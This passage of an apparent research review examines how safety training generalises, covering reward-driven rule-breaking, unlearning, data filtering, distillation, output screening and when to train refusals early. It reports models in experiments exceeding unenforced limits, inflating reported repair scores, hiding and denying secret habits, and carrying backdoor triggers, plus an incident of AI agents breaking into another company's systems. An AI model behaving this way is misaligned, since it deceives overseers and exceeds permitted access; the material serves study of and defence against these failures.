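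The damage can be easy to reverse once someone notices it. OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave no misaligned answers on the test. But the test used open-ended questions, so a model could pass it and still refuse fewer harmful requests than before.

### Reinforcement learning on agent tasks

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models multi-step tasks such as fixing software. If breaking a rule earns more reward than following it, a model that rarely broke the rule before may soon break it most of the time.

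Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks to study this. The instructions state every rule, and a program has confirmed that the model can finish the task without breaking any. But some ways of breaking a rule earn more than any honest solution. In one task, the model completes computing jobs with its own resources and an outside service. The rules limit how many requests it may send to that service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit.

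Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with a reward based only on how much work it completed. Another copy lost 1 point of reward if it broke any rule. If the best honest solution earns 0.70 and the best dishonest one earns 0.95, any penalty above 0.25 makes honesty the better choice, so a penalty of 1 is more than enough. In the table, a profitable violation is a run that broke a rule and earned more than any honest run could.

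| Result on the outside-service task | Before training | Trained on work only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations under the limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on work alone made the model better at the job, including when it had permission to use more of the service. Someone who measured only the work would have seen steady progress and missed the violations. In another task, the model had to repair software and report the results. Training raised the score it reported while it did less actual repair, and profitable violations rose from 1 run in 48 to all 48.

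Profitable violations became common even when only a quarter of the training tasks were tempting. Early in training with that mixture, the model committed them in 18.8% of runs on the outside-service task, compared with 81.3% when every training task was tempting. With tempting tasks still at a quarter, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

Adding the penalty late worked less well than including it from the start. Shen took a model that had already learned to break rules and continued its training, once with the penalty and once without. On the outside-service task, the version trained with the penalty broke rules in 34 of 48 runs, compared with 44 of 48 for the version trained without it.

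### Carrying rules to new tasks

The model trained with the penalty from the start rarely broke the rules when only their wording or scope changed. Shen tested it on 24 new outside-service tasks with different limits and two phrasings of each. Under the stricter limits, it committed 1 profitable violation in 288 runs, compared with 135 for the model trained on work only and 10 for the original model. When the rule changed from one overall limit to a separate limit for each account, it committed 3 in 96 runs, compared with 75 for the work-only model and 15 for the original.

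When the limit went up, the model used the extra requests lawfully in 94 of 96 runs, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the service. A refusal-trained model with the same balance would decline harmful requests in a new language and still answer harmless ones.

Transfer to different kinds of task was less consistent. Shen trained some models on software repair and tested them on dividing a limited budget. Others were trained on resource limits and tested on releasing work under changing rules.

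| Training and test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on work only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to budgets | Profitable violations | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Repair to budgets, newer tasks | Profitable violations | 32% | 45% | 27% |
| Resource limits to changing evidence rules | Finished without breaking a rule | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Resource limits to changing evidence rules and permissions | Finished without breaking a rule | 42% | 45% | 56% |

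Shen mainly compares the penalty with training on work alone. Because training on work alone had made the models worse, this comparison makes the transfer from repair to budgets look larger than it was. The model trained with the penalty committed only three fewer profitable violations than the original model in each set of budget tasks. On the newer set, each model broke at least one rule in 39 of 62 runs.

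The result for changing evidence rules is much stronger. In those tasks, an owner might change the checking rules after the model had passed a check, so the model had to run the check again before publishing. The training on resource limits included nothing like this, yet the share of runs that finished without a violation was 22 percentage points higher than for the original model.

These experiments used one small model and generally compared one trained copy per method, so another training run might give different results. They also measured rule-breaking rather than refusal, and a model could get better at keeping to a budget without refusing more harmful requests.

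### Why safe behaviour may be harder to transfer

The proof by Slutzky and colleagues, introduced earlier, concerns a system that tries to stay close to a target. In one dimension, its distance from the target, *x*, changes at each step according to

next *x* = *ax* + *bu* + *dw*

where *u* is the controller's correction and *w* is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The number *a* is the share of the distance that carries over to the next step. The task sets a number *q*, the penalty for being away from the target, and corrections have a cost *r*. A merely competent controller minimises the average total cost when disturbances are random. A safe controller minimises the cost of the worst disturbances of a given total size.

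A simple case shows the difference. Let *a* be 0.1 and let *b*, *d* and *r* all be 1. The best correction is then a fixed percentage of the current distance, and the percentage depends on the task:

| Penalty for distance, *q* | Competent controller's correction | Safe controller's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.045 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.09 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |

The worst disturbances keep pushing in the same direction, so any distance that carries over builds up. The safe controller therefore starts cancelling that distance at a low penalty and reaches its full correction by *q* = 0.09. The competent controller changes gradually across the whole range.

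Suppose a learner sees only the tasks at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 and draws a straight line between them. At *q* = 0.09, it would predict a competent correction of about 0.5%, close to the true 0.8%, but a safe correction of 0.9%, far below the true 10%. Its error on this new task would be much larger for the safe teacher, even though it copied both teachers perfectly on the tasks it saw.

The Lipschitz constant, introduced earlier, measures the steepest such change. In one dimension, and for small enough values of *a*, the theorem guarantees that

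(safe constant) / (competent constant) ≥ 1 / [*a*(2 + 4*b*²/*r*)]

For the case in the table, the guaranteed ratio is only about 1.7, while the true ratio is 11. But the guaranteed ratio grows without limit as *a* approaches zero.

The researchers then trained learners to copy safe and unsafe teachers. In a ten-dimensional version of the same problem, even with unlimited data on the training tasks, the average error on new tasks was 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the unsafe one. The gap was smaller for the simulated drone described earlier.

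For a more realistic test, they trained a small Llama model to copy GPT-5.2 as it managed customer records in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher followed extra rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On practised tasks, the student's error was 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, the errors were 25.9 and 16.9. These errors measure how far the student's outputs differed from the teacher's, so they don't show how often the student acted unsafely.

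### How far the two findings conflict

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, but Shen found that such training sometimes carried over to quite different tasks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a skill that is harder to transfer can still transfer well enough to be useful.

The models also learned in different ways. Slutzky and colleagues trained student models to copy a teacher model, and they acknowledge that their work doesn't cover learning from direct interaction. Shen's models learned by trial and error and lost reward whenever they broke a rule, so they could learn what to avoid without matching any particular solution.

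Perhaps more importantly, the instructions in every one of Shen's tests stated the current limits and requirements, so the models had to learn to follow written rules they might otherwise ignore. In the customer-records experiment, only the teacher received the safety rules. The student had to work out from examples what safe behaviour would look like on each new task, which is harder.

The results agree in one respect, since Shen's penalty also worked less reliably on tasks less like the training tasks. The changing-evidence result still counts against a broad reading of the theory, because training on resource limits alone produced a large gain on a different kind of rule. A direct comparison would require training the same model on the same tasks by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with and without the rules in its instructions, and counting violations in every case.

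A deployed model usually has to recognise a harmful request without a written rule that names it, as the student had to in the customer-records experiment. But the theory applies less directly to refusal than to agent tasks, because the right response varies little across harmful requests.

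## Removing capabilities, screening outputs and repairing models after discovery

Developers can also limit harm without relying on the model's refusals to cover every capability. They can remove the knowledge that a harmful answer requires, screen requests and answers with a separate model, or repair the model once someone finds a problem.

### Why removal can protect in every input form

The *u* in the exposure formula combines two abilities, because the model has to read the request and also know enough to answer it. Let ρ be the chance that it can read a request in some input form, and *k* the chance that it then knows a harmful answer. Exposure becomes

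*e* = ρ*k*(1 − *r*)

If a developer reduces *k* to 0.05, exposure can't exceed 0.05 in English, Igbo, base64 or a code invented next year, even if refusal fails completely. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which forms the model can read.

This works only if *k* is low in every form. A method that only suppresses answers to English questions might leave the knowledge available in another language, much as refusal can fail to transfer. In the Harry Potter experiment described earlier, forgetting carried over to Spanish, which is encouraging but is little evidence about ciphers or distant languages.

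Removal also does little about harms that require no special knowledge, such as harassment. And because the developer has to specify which knowledge to remove, removal is better suited to unknown forms of input than to unknown kinds of harm.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct method is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data. A classifier flags the documents that contain it, and the developer discards them.

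Accurate labels are hard to get for so much text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a published filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of hazardous documents. But only 44% of the documents it discards are hazardous, and it removes more than 8% of the training data.

A model can still learn from the hazardous documents a filter misses. If the data contain a billion tokens of hazardous text, a filter that catches 98% leaves 20 million. Larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of text. A filter that works poorly in Korean would miss hazardous Korean documents, and a multilingual model might then use what it learned from them to answer in English.

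Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if the capability survives filtering, the developer has to change the filter and train the model again. Sam and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs some knowledge of harm to avoid it, so too much filtering may also make safety training harder. A filter that removes only technical details, such as laboratory protocols, could leave that general knowledge in place.

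### Storing knowledge in parameters that developers can delete

Shilov and colleagues tested a method that copes better with labelling mistakes, called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of the network for the knowledge that the developer wants to remove, and handles text according to its label:

- Text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
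- Unlabelled text can change any parameter.

During training, even unlabelled hazardous text tends to change mainly the reserved parameters, apparently because they already hold related knowledge. After training, the developer sets these parameters to zero.

To measure this effect, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

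They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

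At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

The researchers also measured how easily someone could restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

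| Removal method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |

The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring the knowledge after masking took about two-thirds as many. The small advantage over the weak filter may not be real, because a weakly filtered model that started with equally poor general performance relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

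These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt. One practical advantage is that a single training run produces two models, so a developer could offer the public the version without the knowledge and give vetted medical researchers the complete one.

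### Unlearning after training

Unlearning removes knowledge from a finished model and is much cheaper than training a new one. RMU, the method in the first row of the table, fine-tunes the model to push its activations towards a random direction on hazardous text while keeping them close to their original values on ordinary text.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why this sort of training is easy to undo. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to produce the same outputs as the English one, including on Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its parameters still contained knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

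A third model, trained from random parameters to copy the English model's outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. Training a new model (the student) to copy an existing one (the teacher) is called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that distillation also slowed relearning when the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning. The student copied the teacher's remaining abilities without inheriting the knowledge hidden in the teacher's parameters.

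Starting again from random parameters is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. The damaged parameters were

(1 − α) × (unlearned parameters) + αβ × (random noise)

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage made the knowledge harder to restore but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

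The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. Restoring the knowledge became harder, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired this model with too little data.

Knowing which harm to remove may not be enough to choose an unlearning method. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The objective used to remove knowledge, a variant of RMU, reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%.

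The toxicity objective starts with a direction *dᵢ* at each chosen layer that separates toxic from non-toxic text. For toxic text, training then minimises

Σ (*hᵢ* · *dᵢ*)²

where *hᵢ* is the model's activation at layer *i*. The sum is zero when no activation has any component along its layer's toxicity direction. The researchers used a separate direction for each layer because the direction changes as text passes through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of layers had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5.

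The knowledge objective best balanced forgetting with retained ability in three of the models but failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where the combined score fell from 0.29 to zero. If familiar harms need different objectives, and an objective can fail on a particular model, a developer has little basis for choosing an objective for a harm nobody has studied.

### Compression and distillation as a way to remove unknown skills

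Anwar and colleagues suggested that compressing and distilling a model might make it lose obscure skills that its developer doesn't know about. They noted that GPT-4 Turbo, which they describe as a compressed and distilled version of GPT-4, was considerably worse than GPT-4 at reading and answering ciphers. The example is only suggestive, because the two models may have differed in other ways too.

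Compression would help only if it removed obscure skills before useful ones and left refusal intact. Developers compress models mainly by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, or by pruning, which sets some parameters to zero. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured how both methods affected mathematics, code and question answering. Across twelve public models, the skill that suffered most varied from one model family to another. In a more controlled set of models, one common form of quantisation did little damage at four bits or more but a great deal at three. Pruning losses rose steeply once more than about a fifth of the parameters were removed. The study didn't test obscure skills, but it found no fixed order in which skills decline, which is a reason not to assume that obscure ones go first.

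Backdoors are a closer comparison because they are narrow behaviours that developers may not know about. Iwahana and colleagues tested compression and their own defence on the same backdoors. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse harmful requests containing the trigger.

| Trigger | No compression | 4-bit quantisation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 83% | 75% |
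| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 69% | 71% |

The pruning was light because it affected only a small add-on to the model, removing half of the add-on's weights. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested heavier pruning. For a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers, removing half of the model's attention heads or layers cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to about 44%, where guessing would get 25%. This kind of pruning worked better on backdoors that suppressed refusal, weakening them more than it weakened general ability.

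*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantisation can reverse earlier unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this as a rounding effect. If a model's parameters range from −1 to 1, four bits divide that range into 16 steps of 0.125 each. A change from 0.50 to 0.52 made by unlearning then disappears, because both values round to 0.50. With eight bits, the steps are about 0.008 wide, so the two values stay distinct. When enough parameters round back to their old values, the quantised model is nearly the same as one that never underwent unlearning. A newer method, *KUDA* (2026), largely avoided the problem at four and eight bits, although four-bit quantisation somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

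Small changes from refusal training could vanish in the same way. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) makes the related conjecture that distillation partly overwrites the parameters that hold a model's safety training. A compressed model that is slightly worse at reading ciphers but refuses much less often would be more dangerous than the original.

### What students inherit through distillation

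One argument that distillation is better suited to removing unknown skills is that a student can learn only what its teacher's outputs reveal. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. The student's training data contained no examples of the triggered refusal.

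When students were trained only on the teachers' written answers to ordinary instructions, they refused an average of 1.1% of triggered requests, compared with 0.75% before training. When they were trained on the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token, they refused an average of 57.5%, and the highest rate was 85.5%. Those probabilities can contain information about behaviour that never appears in the written text.

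Knowledge passed to the students more easily. The smallest student's accuracy on hard science questions rose by 5.05 percentage points when it learned from the written answers of a teacher trained on a set of such questions. It didn't improve when it learned from a teacher without that training. Distillation through text may therefore lose a narrow behaviour that depends on a trigger but keep broader knowledge. The ability to read a cipher could count as either.

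The result is less predictable if even a few training examples contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a two-letter trigger in 5% of the students' prompts and counted how often each model gave a fixed refusal. They also tried other two-letter strings that weren't meant to trigger anything.

| Model family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / other strings | Student: trigger / other strings |
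|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
| Gemma, random position | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% |

The first student lost the backdoor, the Gemma student responded to more strings than its teacher did, and the last student became more selective. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor from the 150 examples that contained it, even when the researchers replaced the teacher's other answers with human ones.

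Hidden traits can also pass through text that appears unrelated to them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 teacher models that each had a secret habit, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests, and had learned to deny it. They trained student models on the teachers' responses to ordinary chat prompts. When asked directly, the students admitted the habit in up to 65% of answers on average, versus about 22% for the teachers. Removing every example in which the habit was visible made no significant difference. The effect was much weaker when the student and teacher came from different base models.

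Most of these students were pretrained before distillation, so they may already have had obscure skills of their own. The experiments tested whether students pick up a teacher's hidden behaviour, so they don't show whether distillation removes hidden skills a student already has. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a student with random parameters is a better candidate, because it has no earlier skills to keep. But Lee and colleagues had already suppressed the skill they wanted to remove. An unknown skill would be left out only if neither the training data nor the teacher's outputs taught it, and a developer can't easily check that without knowing what the skill is.

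### Screening requests and answers

A developer can leave the skill in place and use a separate classifier to block harmful requests or answers. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as one of the most common ways to control a deployed model.

To build a classifier from written rules, a developer describes what is allowed and forbidden in each area. A language model then writes requests and answers on both sides of each boundary, including harmless ones that look suspicious. Other programs translate, encode and reword these examples, which keep their original labels because their meaning hasn't changed. The developer trains the classifier on the full set and uses ordinary conversations to set the confidence threshold for blocking. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

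Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would block 9,500 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked requests would be harmful. Raising the threshold for blocking would block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

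Screening also takes time and computing power for every conversation. A classifier with a tenth as many parameters as the main model adds roughly a tenth to the computation if it reads every token. Developers can avoid much of this computation by checking every conversation with a small classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier uses 1% as much computation as the main model, the larger one uses 50%, and 4% of conversations go to the larger one, screening adds 1% + (0.04 × 50%) = 3%.

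A small first classifier is also the most likely to miss a request in an unfamiliar form. It can't reliably classify text it can't decode, which is why Wei and colleagues called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Training it on translated and encoded examples helps only with the forms the developer thought to include. Screening the answer helps if the model replies to a coded request in plain English, but a user can ask for a coded reply too.

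A screening system can treat text it can't read as suspicious and send it to a more capable classifier. It can also have the main model, which evidently understands the text, translate the conversation into English, and then screen the translation. This would fail if the model translated inaccurately or followed the coded instructions instead of translating them. Blocking all text the system can't read would be safer, but it would also block speakers of rare languages and programmers who work with encoded data.

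Restrictions on actions don't have this problem. A banking assistant without permission to send money to new accounts can't do so, however someone words or encodes the request. Siddiqui and colleagues describe more flexible systems that track where information came from and, for example, prevent an untrusted web page's text from triggering a payment. These systems can offer guarantees that classifiers can't, provided the labels for trusted information are right. But they control what a model does with its tools, so they don't prevent it from writing a harmful answer.

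### Repair after discovery

A repair begins when a user, tester or monitoring system finds harmful answers in some unexpected form. The developer reproduces the problem, collects examples and generates variants with different requests, along with harmless requests in the same form. After retraining the model, the developer checks that it refuses the harmful variants, answers the harmless requests and hasn't lost other skills. A temporary filter can limit the damage until the new version replaces the old one.

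Retraining may take only a few hundred examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 394 to close the past-tense gap, although over-refusal rose. To remove a backdoor they had planted, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests containing the backdoor's trigger, each paired with a refusal. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse between 74% and 79% of requests with the trigger before this training, and 1% or less afterward.

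Refusal examples without the trigger worked much less well. Fine-tuning the models only on ordinary harmful requests and refusals cut the failure rate from 84% to 58% for the unknown random string, from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 24% for sentence structure. Knowing the form of the request therefore makes a repair far more effective. A backdoor that researchers have just planted may be easier to remove than a weakness that depends on skills from pretraining, so real repairs could work less well than these did.

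If retraining needs so little data, most of the delay in repairing a model may come from finding the problem and testing the new version. People could have used prompts written in base64 or ciphers to exploit GPT-4 for months before researchers published these weaknesses. A repair also can't take back answers the model has already given.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but can't change or delete the copies users have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the harmful answers has a reason to keep an old one. Users can also switch off a classifier or undo a repair with further fine-tuning. For these reasons, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust protection for open-weight models.

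### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. Whether behaviour is aligned often depends on context. The same question may be appropriate in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere, so attackers present harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues would prohibit detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever reason the user gave.

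They worry that developers who treat capability limits as a by-product of alignment training will rely too heavily on that training. If capability control were a separate goal, developers would also filter data, use unlearning and restrict the deployed system, so that one measure could catch what another missed. They also conjecture that most of the performance lost to safety training comes from limiting capabilities rather than from alignment itself.

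The strongest objection is that removing a capability may be impossible without damaging useful knowledge. Virology helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, and a model might reconstruct a deleted fact from the harmless knowledge that remains. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal is still worthwhile if it makes harmful answers harder to get, because most attackers have limited resources. Shilov and colleagues' results support this, since restoring biology knowledge took about seven times as much text after masking as after unlearning.

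That reply justifies removal as a deterrent, but Siddiqui and colleagues aim for an absolute limit. The deterrent may also weaken over time. Marosi and Antal found that models needed less data to acquire a withheld skill as their general ability improved, so removal that protects one generation of models could be much easier to reverse in the next.

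## When training ahead of discovery is worth its cost

Removal and repair both depend on someone identifying the problem, so a developer still has to decide whether to train refusal for skills nobody has elicited. Such training has drawbacks from the day of release, even if the skills never appear.

### The argument for training early

The argument rests on three premises:

- Some harmful uses of a model's skills will come to light only after release.
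- Repair takes time, and people can misuse the model until it is finished.
- Training now lowers exposure, the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer, during that time.

If all three hold, training ahead prevents some harmful answers that a later repair would not. They say nothing about what the training costs.

There is good evidence that harmful uses surface after release. Outsiders took four to five months after GPT-4's release to publish its weaknesses to prompts written in base64 and ciphers. Developers also can't count on unusual forms of input to spoil a model's answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such inputs degrade the answers of Anthropic's stronger models less than those of its weaker ones.

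But even if some new skill is almost certain to appear, any particular one may be unlikely to. If 100 possible skills each have an independent 1% chance of appearing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Training separately for all 100 would, on average, prepare the model for one skill that appears and 99 that don't. The near-certainty that something will appear is therefore a better reason to train refusals that generalise than to train for each skill on a list.

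Developers can fix a problem quickly once they know about it. Anthropic believes it can rapidly block newly discovered attacks by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them, and OpenAI runs a response programme around the clock. But misuse can begin long before developers learn of the problem, because people who find a harmful use have a reason to keep quiet about it.

For new kinds of harm, developers may also need a long time to establish that a problem exists. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons. The results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available before such a long study ends.

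The premise that training now lowers exposure is the least certain. Refusal training in 44 languages carried over well to 16 others, but training against one kind of attack gave much less protection against others. Training can make a large difference for a harm the developer already has in mind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose both the harm and the tests, so these figures aren't evidence about skills it had not thought of.

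### What companies do before they are sure

Leading developers already introduce some safeguards before they know a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. The protections are meant to stop people from using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

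Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the protections when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Starting early gave Anthropic time to test and refine them. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold for needing them. A developer can easily switch off a classifier, but removing trained refusals requires more training, so adding them by mistake is harder to reverse.

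OpenAI has made similar choices. In 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

Later tests confirmed a suspected capability in OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused work that did not meet the new requirements, and expanded its testing of safeguards. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it released the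 model. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have lost 25 days of preparation or released the model later.

This caution was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. The company was also responding to a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Most of the spending the paper describes went towards containing and monitoring models, so it gives little idea of what extra refusal training would cost.

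### Safety margins

A developer can also set a safety margin, so that safeguards take effect before a model reaches a dangerous level of performance. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80% on some test, scores rise by at most 3 points a month, and the developer tests every six months. The model could gain 18 points between tests, so the developer needs to act at 62%. If better elicitation could later add another 10 points, the developer needs to act at 52%.

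Google DeepMind described this kind of system in a 2025 version of its framework. The early tests have an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If progress is too fast for the safety buffer, the company can test more often or change the threshold.

It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in scale. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It replaced the fixed number with informal estimates in October 2024.

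The current frameworks still call for early action, but they leave more to judgement. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The company found it too rigid to list the exact controls that future capabilities will require, so the policy now focuses on what a developer would have to argue to show that the risks are low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February 2026 rewrite, favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not keep in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

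Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to help it identify risks sooner. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. OpenAI plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

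All these policies deal with dangers that somebody has named. A developer can set an alert level for hacking because it has a hacking test, but not for an encoding that nobody has thought to test. Company practice is therefore stronger support for acting before a capability is confirmed than for acting before anyone has imagined it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a developer might weigh the costs. Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that a model turns out to answer harmful requests in some unfamiliar form, and that this gap would draw 200 harmful requests a day. Training ahead would cut exposure in that form from 0.9 to 0.1. For each day the gap stays open, the expected number of harmful answers avoided is

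0.3 × 200 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 48

Training ahead would avoid 240 harmful answers if the developer could repair the gap in 5 days, and 17,520 if nobody repaired it for a year.

Now suppose the training also makes the model wrongly refuse 2,000 harmless requests a day, or 730,000 a year. For a service that receives 100 million requests a day, that is only one in 50,000. Training ahead pays only if preventing one harmful answer is worth at least this many wrongful refusals:

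break-even = wrongful refusals in a year / (probability of a gap × harmful requests a day × fall in exposure × days open)

The result is about 3,040 wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented for the 5-day repair, and 42 for the year without a repair. Many people would accept 3,040 wrongful refusals to prevent one detailed answer about building a weapon that could kill thousands, but few would accept that many to prevent one insulting message.

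The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Version of the example | Harmful answers avoided | Break-even number of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gap open for 5 days | 240 | 3,042 |
| Gap open for 125 days | 6,000 | 122 |
| Gap open for a year | 17,520 | 42 |
| 5 days, probability of 0.03 | 24 | 30,417 |
| 5 days, exposure falls only to 0.6 | 90 | 8,111 |
| 5 days, exposure falls to zero | 270 | 2,704 |
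| 5 days, 20 wrongful refusals a day | 240 | 30 |

The 125-day version allows four months for the developer to learn of the gap, which is roughly how long GPT-4's encoding weaknesses took to become public, and five days to repair it. A fast repair team doesn't help much during those four months.

The break-even number would halve if the probability, the number of harmful requests, the fall in exposure or the time open doubled. But some inputs can vary much more than others. The time open differs by a factor of 73 between the two original cases, and the number of wrongful refusals could easily be 100 times lower or higher. Exposure already falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so even perfect training would add little. The probability can rise only from 0.3 to 1, but for an obscure skill it could be far below 0.3. A developer therefore learns most by estimating how long a gap would stay open, how many harmless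 requests the training would block, and how bad the harmful answers would be.

The 5-day case is slightly biased against training ahead, because repairs can cause wrongful refusals too. If the repair added 2,000 a day for the remaining 360 days, waiting would cause an expected 0.3 × 2,000 × 360 = 216,000 wrongful refusals. Training ahead would then cause only 514,000 more than waiting, and the break-even number would fall to about 2,140.

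### Wasted effort

In the example, there is a 70% chance that the gap never appears and the developer has trained for nothing. If the developer trained for a list of unlikely skills, most of the work would be wasted.

However, some of that work can be reused for the next model, such as a program that translates or encodes safety examples. Anthropic first prepared its protections for models that might never have needed them, and it now maintains them as its standard against chemical and biological weapons. In 2026, it said it had been able to introduce them at reasonable cost.

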